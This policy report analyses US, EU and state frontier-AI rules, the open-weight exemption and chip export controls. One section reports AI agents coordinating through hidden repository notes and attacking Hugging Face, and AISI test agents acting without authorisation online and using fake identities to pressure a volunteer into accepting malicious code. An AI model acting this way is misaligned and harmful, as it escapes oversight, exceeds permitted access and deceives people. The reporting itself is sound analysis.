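It is unclear how much developers have used the framework. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted access to "all the models", but he did not name any company that had provided an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating.

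Two weeks later, companies still had basic questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. A White House official said implementation work was continuing. The clearest examples of cooperation predate the framework. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model to the government before release.

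The administration has since put more emphasis on companies checking themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord that calls for internal controls, a team to make sure they work, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with the June order, which gave the government a direct role in examining models. The accord, however, covers more kinds of danger than the order, including biological and chemical threats.

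At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines are easier to check than the original promises. But an auditor can only report on what a company lets it see, and when the Associated Press reported on the accord in November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

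CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a weak position to fill the gap. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office asked about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Even if the evaluations continue, companies can't use unpublished results to choose a model.

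### How the framework affects different developers

Suppose Anthropic is finishing a successor to Mythos 5.2. It asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA runs the classified test. If the model is covered, Anthropic can provide access for up to 30 days and agree with officials on who gets the model first. The framework gives no one the power to stop the release afterwards. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The June episode partly supports his description, at least for closed developers, because they know the government can use other powers against a company.

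The NSA also wants to use these models itself. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to assess its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This gives the NSA expertise, but it also means the agency may discover a flaw during a review and have a reason to keep it for its own operations, while the Treasury's clearinghouse exists to get flaws repaired.

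Amazon's Ergo does not go through this process because Amazon publishes the model's weights. The company avoids a delay, but it gets no official finding that the model is safe enough to release. Nolan reports that open developers do not know whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Open developers might be able to get a model tested under a separate agreement with CAISI, but they would not get the trusted-partner arrangement.

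A developer can also fall into both categories. Meta sold access to Muse Spark before publishing Muse Spark Open. If it did the same with a more dangerous model, the framework would apply to the closed launch but apparently not to the later publication of weights, even though only publishing the weights is irreversible. The review of the closed version would still be useful if the two versions were similar and officials had tested the model without its safeguards.

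The Chinese company Moonshot has little reason to volunteer for an American review, with or without an exemption. The consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The American government can still test such a model once the weights are public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July. But by then the government has missed the period before publication, when a warning would help defenders most.

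Chinese open models are already common in American business. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of token requests from the United States through the marketplace OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (A token is a short piece of text that providers use as a unit to measure use.) Some companies take their own precautions. DoorDash, the delivery company, treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. These measures protect DoorDash from a faulty model, but not from an attacker who uses the same model against it.

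### Which risks the government tests

The order's benchmark covers one kind of danger. The framework's wording about national security might allow more, but no public document describes further tests.

| Risk | Examination before release |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by users of a closed model | Classified benchmark, if an American developer submits the model |
| Cyberattacks by users of an open-weight model | None under the framework |
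| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Outside the order's benchmark; the accord relies on companies' controls |
| A model escaping while its developer tests it | Mostly missed, because the review comes close to release |
| Hidden defects in a foreign open model | None; agencies and users can examine it after publication |

The July intrusion at Hugging Face shows what a test just before release can miss. OpenAI had loosened its models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. Its researchers later traced the incident back to early May. According to the conference account that Nolan summarises, agents evaluating an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later shared partial attacks and divided up work. A government review of the nearly finished model would have come too late to prevent this.

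Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic confirmed three intrusions by its models, and Meta disclosed one. Axios found in September that the framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents before a model's release. Without one, developers may repeat mistakes that others have already investigated.

Government testers can cause the same problem. Britain's AISI disclosed in August that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the result does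 not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. It still supports the framework's emphasis on secure environments and logs.

### Should open weights be exempt?

Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot fix or withdraw downloaded copies. Users can also remove the safeguards, so a useful test would have to measure what the model can do without them. The government exempts open weights, which concentrates its testing on the models whose flaws are easiest to correct after release.

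Criminals already make some use of open models. The security company CrowdStrike has reported on attackers' use of DeepSeek, and someone who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer. It is harder to say how much harm this adds, since attackers can also misuse closed services. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved closed models, so keeping weights private does not prevent attacks.

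The exemption changes the outcome only for an open model that would otherwise qualify. Supporters could reply that open models are less capable, as Dahlkamp and colleagues observe in comparing the leading American systems with their open competitors, but a model below the threshold would not be covered even without the exemption. One open model that may qualify is GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August. It was no longer state of the art by then, but software that Mythos could break into in April was still at risk from GLM-5.3 if its owners had not repaired it.

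The argument from foreign competition is stronger, though it applies mainly to compulsory rules. The US government cannot make Moonshot wait 30 days, and delaying only American open models could push customers towards Chinese ones. A voluntary review would put American developers at less of a disadvantage. Amazon could have refused one for Ergo, and a full 30-day wait would have increased the model's lag behind the first comparable closed model from 175 days to 205.

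People disagree about whether the exemption helps Chinese companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open models a boost. The open developers in Nolan's account instead fear that closed models will gain from official approval. The companies that Uren discusses say they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. This suggests that a model's review status matters little to private customers, though it may matter more to government buyers.

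Defenders need open models too, as the Hugging Face investigators found when Claude's safeguards hindered their work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in open weights, argues that they strengthen AI security more generally. This is a good argument against banning open models but a weak one against testing them, since a voluntary review would delay publication by a few weeks at most. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that an open developer can give defenders a head start and still publish its model.

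Open developers may reasonably fear that a test would become the first step towards a ban. Some officials have considered restrictions on open-weight models, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed that a company can comply with the government and still lose its customers for weeks. The exemption protects American open developers from that risk. It also fits the administration's wish to spread these developers' models abroad, which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described on the day officials told companies about the exemption. He wants American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, so its security will matter to people far beyond the United States.

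Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. That would remove the exemption and developers' choice to opt out, but the US government would still have no direct way to make Moonshot submit a model before publishing it in China.

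## Binding safety law and its treatment of open models

The voluntary American testing framework exempts open-weight models. The binding laws on frontier models, in the European Union and three American states, do not exempt the most powerful open-weight models. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their safety plans and report accidents. None of them requires a developer to get official approval before publishing weights.

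### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used about 10^23 FLOP or more. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

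Open-source developers do not have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, though they still owe the copyright policy and the data summary. This exemption makes sense for a small model, because companies that build on it can examine it themselves. But the conditions are strict. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists them as a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the model's architecture, weights and usage information. Moonshot and Alibaba ask hosts for a share of revenue, which probably counts as monetisation, so some well-known open-weight models would not qualify at any size.

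The relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can contest the classification with evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk despite having them, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*. Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so the threshold is well below today's frontier.

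The act treats open and closed developers alike above 10^25 FLOP. This is stricter than the American framework but less strict than what Z.ai's own staff recommended, which was a lower danger threshold for open models.

### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

The act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers a more detailed way to meet them. Independent experts prepared the code, which appeared on 10 July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for complying with the act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who don't sign the code must find another way to show that they comply.

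The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Anthropic signed too. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the Commission's list that August.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. The complaint about overreach is more serious, because a voluntary code can become a rule that no legislature passed if regulators treat it as the normal route to compliance. The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta has to comply with the act anyway and now has less guidance on how to do so. Mistral, which also publishes its weights, signed the code, so open weights do not explain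 Meta's refusal.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions in which it assesses compliance and clarifies questions. It is unclear whether it has yet gone beyond these discussions with any developer.

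Withdrawing an open model would do little about copies that people had already downloaded. Access to evaluate the model is more useful, if the EU AI Office asks for it before publication. The office would need staff who can test a frontier model in the weeks available. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

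Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The main recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but kept the duties on model developers. It also gave the AI Office sole oversight of applications built by the developer of the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model therefore has one main supervisor in Brussels. The rule does not cover a chatbot that a German company builds on Alibaba's weights, so national authorities keep a larger role there.

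### California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first American law on frontier models, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. All three apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
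| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

When a covered developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these duties in detail and finds only modest differences between the states.

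The Illinois audit is the main exception. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, auditors check whether a company complies with its own framework. The audit should expose broken promises, but a company that promised very little could pass easily.

All of these duties still apply to open-weight releases. California counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that offers access through an API. But some duties are much less effective for open models. For example, a developer can't report an incident involving a private copy of its model if it never learns of the incident.

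The revenue test creates a larger gap. It spares small companies the cost of writing a framework, which is sensible if their models are also less dangerous. But the danger from published weights depends on what the model can do and has almost nothing to do with the developer's income. Open developers earn much less from their models than closed developers do, as the spending on OpenRouter showed. A start-up with revenue of $300 million could publish a model as capable as Anthropic's and still owe no framework.

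### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have moved most of the state duties into federal law, added audits every six months by licensed outside organisations, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption.

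States could still have regulated how people use AI, but many laws cover both development and use. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the clause would apply to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze.

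The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act has three tiers of duties, each adding to the one before.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report at release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Public safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
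| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed outside assessors judge whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The top tier goes further than Illinois because assessors would judge the safeguards themselves as well as the company's compliance with its own plan. But the standard for adequate safeguards is loose, requiring only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could easily disagree about that, especially for an open model whose uses nobody can fully observe.

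The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no exemption for open weights. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. In that case, a company that sold access to a model in April and published the weights in August would owe a second report. The voluntary framework apparently has no such second check.

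The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights might have no obligation to comply.

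This procedure could give closed developers some protection. The government could not use any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. Anthropic had no such procedure when it switched off Fable 5 in June. Officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the midterm elections changed those plans by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade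 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still unreleased at the end of the month. If the present Congress does not pass the original bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One open model under each law

Suppose an American company called Larch publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Larch earns $800 million a year and has spent $4 billion on AI development over three years. A smaller firm fine-tunes the model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In the last column of the table, the original developer is instead a company of the same size in Asia, with no office in Europe or the United States.

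| Law | Larch | The firm that fine-tunes | A foreign developer with no local office |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties | Usually none as a model developer | Same duties, and it must appoint an EU representative |
| State laws | Framework, release report, incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Probably none | Same duties, hard to enforce |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Similar duties, plus registration and a yearly audit | Probably none, though a suspension could cover its version | Same duties, hard to enforce |

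If Larch had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the American rows would be empty and the European one would not change.

The table simplifies the fine-tuning firm's position. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It used far less. But if Larch never disclosed its compute and the firm cannot work it out, a substitute threshold applies. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives this as a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm exceeds that, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore expose companies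 that build on its model to these duties.

In American law, the uncertainty comes from the definition of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so the firm's version has a total of about 2.05 × 10^26 operations. The more natural reading is that the firm must have done the required amount of training itself, which would exclude it, but a regulator would have to decide.

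None of these rules is likely to catch someone who removes a model's safeguards, because doing so takes so little compute. GLM-5.3 raises a similar problem, because its large gain in hacking skill came entirely from post-training. Compute thresholds are a reasonable way to find the companies that build frontier models but a poor way to detect dangerous changes to those models.

The EU deals with developers based abroad most directly, by requiring them to appoint a representative whom regulators can contact. If a foreign company clearly states that its model is not for the European market, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product there as the provider, so the obligations fall on a company that regulators can reach. The FRONTIER Act would require a large foreign developer to register with the Commerce Department and list any American offices, but not to open one.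 A court could fine the developer $10,000 a day for failing to register, but might have no practical way to collect.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before anyone could offer it on the American market. Such a requirement could work on hosts and business customers, who have assets in the country and reputations to protect. It would do little about an attacker who downloads the weights from a server abroad.

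### Should one national law replace the state laws?

The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on 1 December that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from tax revenue generated by faster AI adoption, but the figure depends on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

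This argument is weak for frontier safety, though it may be sound for AI law as a whole, since states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 by the association's count. Small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations, and the three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid the laws by leaving those states.

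A better case for federal law is that Congress can do things the states have not. The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power to suspend a model and a licensing system for assessors. Its large tier starts at $50 million in revenue over three years, so it would also cover some companies that the states' revenue test leaves out. An open developer that spends heavily but earns little would be more likely to need a safety framework under the Act.

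Opponents of preemption fear that it would remove the only binding duties American frontier developers have. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025 would have done this, because it included no safety rules in return. The objection also applies to the Trump administration's attempts to override the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier safety bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate.

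The objection is less convincing against the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and substitute federal duties that are often stronger. State attorneys general could receive the companies' reports and sue over violations, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. States would also keep their general consumer and criminal laws and their rules protecting children.

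The first of two remaining problems with the text is timing. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. The word "new" leaves open whether the clause covers existing state laws. If courts decide it does, California's framework requirement could lapse up to a year before the federal one began. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

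Second, preemption in the FRONTIER Act has no end date, unlike the three-year clause in the June draft. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected even to the shorter period: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Permanent preemption would leave states unable to respond if Congress were slow to update its rules.

Trahan's federal minimum would solve both problems, but it would not give industry the uniformity it wants. It would also lead to disputes over which state laws are stricter, though a 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one. The larger obstacle is political, because Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. President Trump, whose administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, can also veto whatever passes. The state laws will therefore probably remain the main source of binding safety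 duties for American frontier developers through 2027.

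## American controls on chips, cloud computing, model weights and model outputs

American safety law can do little about a developer in Beijing with no American office, but many Chinese developers still depend on American technology. They train on chips designed by Nvidia and, according to American companies, on the outputs of American models. The US government tries to use that dependence to slow them down, mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that decides which exports need a licence. BIS controls chips and, since November 2026, the renting of chips abroad. It also made a rule on model weights but never enforced it. Control over outputs rests mainly with the companies that sell them.

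| Item | Who needs permission in December 2026 | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Anyone supplying China, Chinese-owned companies elsewhere or certain other countries | Smuggling, front companies, renting |
| Rented computing | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies above a threshold | Hidden ownership, many small rentals |
| Weights of closed models | Nobody, under the withdrawn weights rule | Theft |
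| Outputs | Customers, under the developer's terms of service | Fake accounts, resellers, other companies' models |

### Chips

BIS decides which chips to control largely by their speed. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. TPP accounts for length because a chip can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long.

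Exporting the H100 chip to China has required a licence since 2022, which BIS normally refused. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check who will buy the chips and who will use them remotely. Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, remain effectively barred.

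The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). These companies included Alibaba and Baidu, which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Not all the approved chips were necessarily delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences. A licence system also depends on sellers knowing who their customers are. In October a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s although it was on an American export blacklist.

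In the best-known allegation about Blackwell chips, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, and used them in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, The Information reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on Blackwell chips and had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough. The two accounts are compatible, since a Chinese cloud provider can run servers in Thailand.

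A later and much smaller deal is better documented. Bloomberg found filings with regulators in Beijing showing that Moonshot signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about 350% above the going rate in the United States. At that price, a Chinese developer gets less than a quarter of the hardware an American one gets for the same money.

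Whether Moonshot broke the rules in Thailand depends partly on whether it bought the servers or rented them. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell these chips to a company with headquarters in China, even if the chips never go there. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anyone who sold the servers to Moonshot therefore needed a licence. If Moonshot rented the servers, its position in July was much less clear.

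### Renting chips in other countries

For several years, Chinese companies usually got around the chip controls by using chips abroad over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this gap to the 2023 rule, which covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and many of their new data centres served Chinese customers.

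Moonshot tried to rent clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe this year, according to CNBC's sources. One of them said the proposed terms required Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more up front than a customer from outside China. The cloud companies and their lenders wanted to recover their money quickly in case Washington banned such deals.

On 19 November 2026, Washington introduced a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo in the same way. BIS (2026) says that the rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s would reach the threshold,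 close to the figure of roughly 750 in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

A cluster of that size is small for frontier training. Running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, its chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the American state laws on frontier models apply. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing to fine-tune a model or serve a modest number of customers, but not enough to train a frontier model from scratch.

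The duty to comply falls on those who supply or hold the chips, so Moonshot cannot satisfy the rule by applying for permission as a customer. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier must find out whether Chinese companies own or control any of the data centre's customers. The data centre's operator also needs a licence for the change of use if it later starts renting enough of its chips to Chinese companies, even if someone else imported the chips.

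Several provisions deal with obvious ways of hiding a Chinese customer:

- BIS adds together data centres that share work as a single system. An operator that rents out 500 H100s in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Singapore is over the threshold.
- A customer from a permitted country counts if it is training a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
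- If a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

The one exemption is for computing used only to recommend products or content, such as the videos a social media app suggests. It does not cover any system that generates new content.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Operators that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

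The same rule sets a simpler requirement for exports to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips there, whatever the buyer intends to do with them, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. The licence requirement also applies to buyers with no connection to China, such as a Malaysian hospital group that wants its own AI servers. This conflicts with the aim of getting other countries to build on American technology.

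### How secure the cloud rule is

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The agency also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate never voted on it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the rule.

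BIS has a stronger case when someone ships chips to a data centre, because that is a physical export. Its case is weaker when an operator already has the chips and accepts a Chinese customer. BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, although the chips don't move.

The agency also says that some past rentals were illegal because the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable. The earlier advice on cloud services gives data centres a good argument that they could not have known a licence was required. If BIS is right, however, Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand may have been unlawful even if it only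 rented them.

The easiest way around the new rule is probably to rent many small clusters. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, and each cluster would be below the threshold. Training across distant sites is slower and more difficult, but Moonshot's engineers reportedly had to connect separate data centres to train Kimi K3. BIS might argue that the customer's own connections link the sites, but an operator could easily be unaware of the other nine.

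### Effects on Chinese release schedules

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training computers and prefers overseas providers. Its major releases usually come about six months apart. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all overseas computing, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. The same person estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. The Information reported that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

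These estimates are for a complete loss of access, but BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot is looking for other suppliers, including Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in how bad its prospects appear, and might exaggerate the damage to win sympathy from Beijing or play it down to reassure investors.

Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence about the cloud rule. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), in November. One of Reuters' sources said that American defences against distillation had already helped put the model behind schedule, and that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size and builds on an existing model.

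Developers need a large cluster for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, while answers from a stronger model are most useful in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution therefore expects distillation defences to soon slow small updates, and the cloud rule to do more damage to new flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the damage would also vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend processors.

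### What the defence bill would add

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. His was the last approval the chip bills needed before a final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip bills have a good chance of becoming law, although the White House could still press for changes.

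The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Current policy already keeps Blackwells out, so the ban would mainly matter if this president or a future one wanted to allow them. The act's language against remote access by Chinese companies could also strengthen the weak legal basis of the November rule. As introduced, the act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could stop a licence in that time only by enacting a joint resolution, which a president who favoured the sale could veto.

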